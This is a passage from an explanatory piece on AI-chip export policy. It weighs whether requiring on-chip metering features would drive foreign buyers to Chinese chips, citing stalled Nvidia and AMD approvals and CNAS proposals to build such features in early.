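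Foreign buyers could turn to Chinese chips, which would cost American companies sales and increase the number of chips without meters. Security requirements have already made some exports less attractive. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped. According to The Indian Express, American national security requirements were holding up Nvidia's shipments and might lead China not to buy the chips. Those requirements didn't include meters, but a buyer who disliked them is unlikely to want a chip that needs new permission every week.

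The weight of this objection depends on what metering would replace. Manufacturers can easily lose customers if it replaces unrestricted sales, but can only gain them if it replaces a ban. CNAS warns that broad export controls also encourage other countries to build supply chains without American companies. A mandate would at least keep manufacturers that add meters from losing business to American competitors that don't.

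CNAS suggests building the features into chips early and leaving them unused until a government needs them. This would keep the stock of chips without metering from growing. But buyers would have to accept chips that a government could start restricting later, on terms nobody has written yet.
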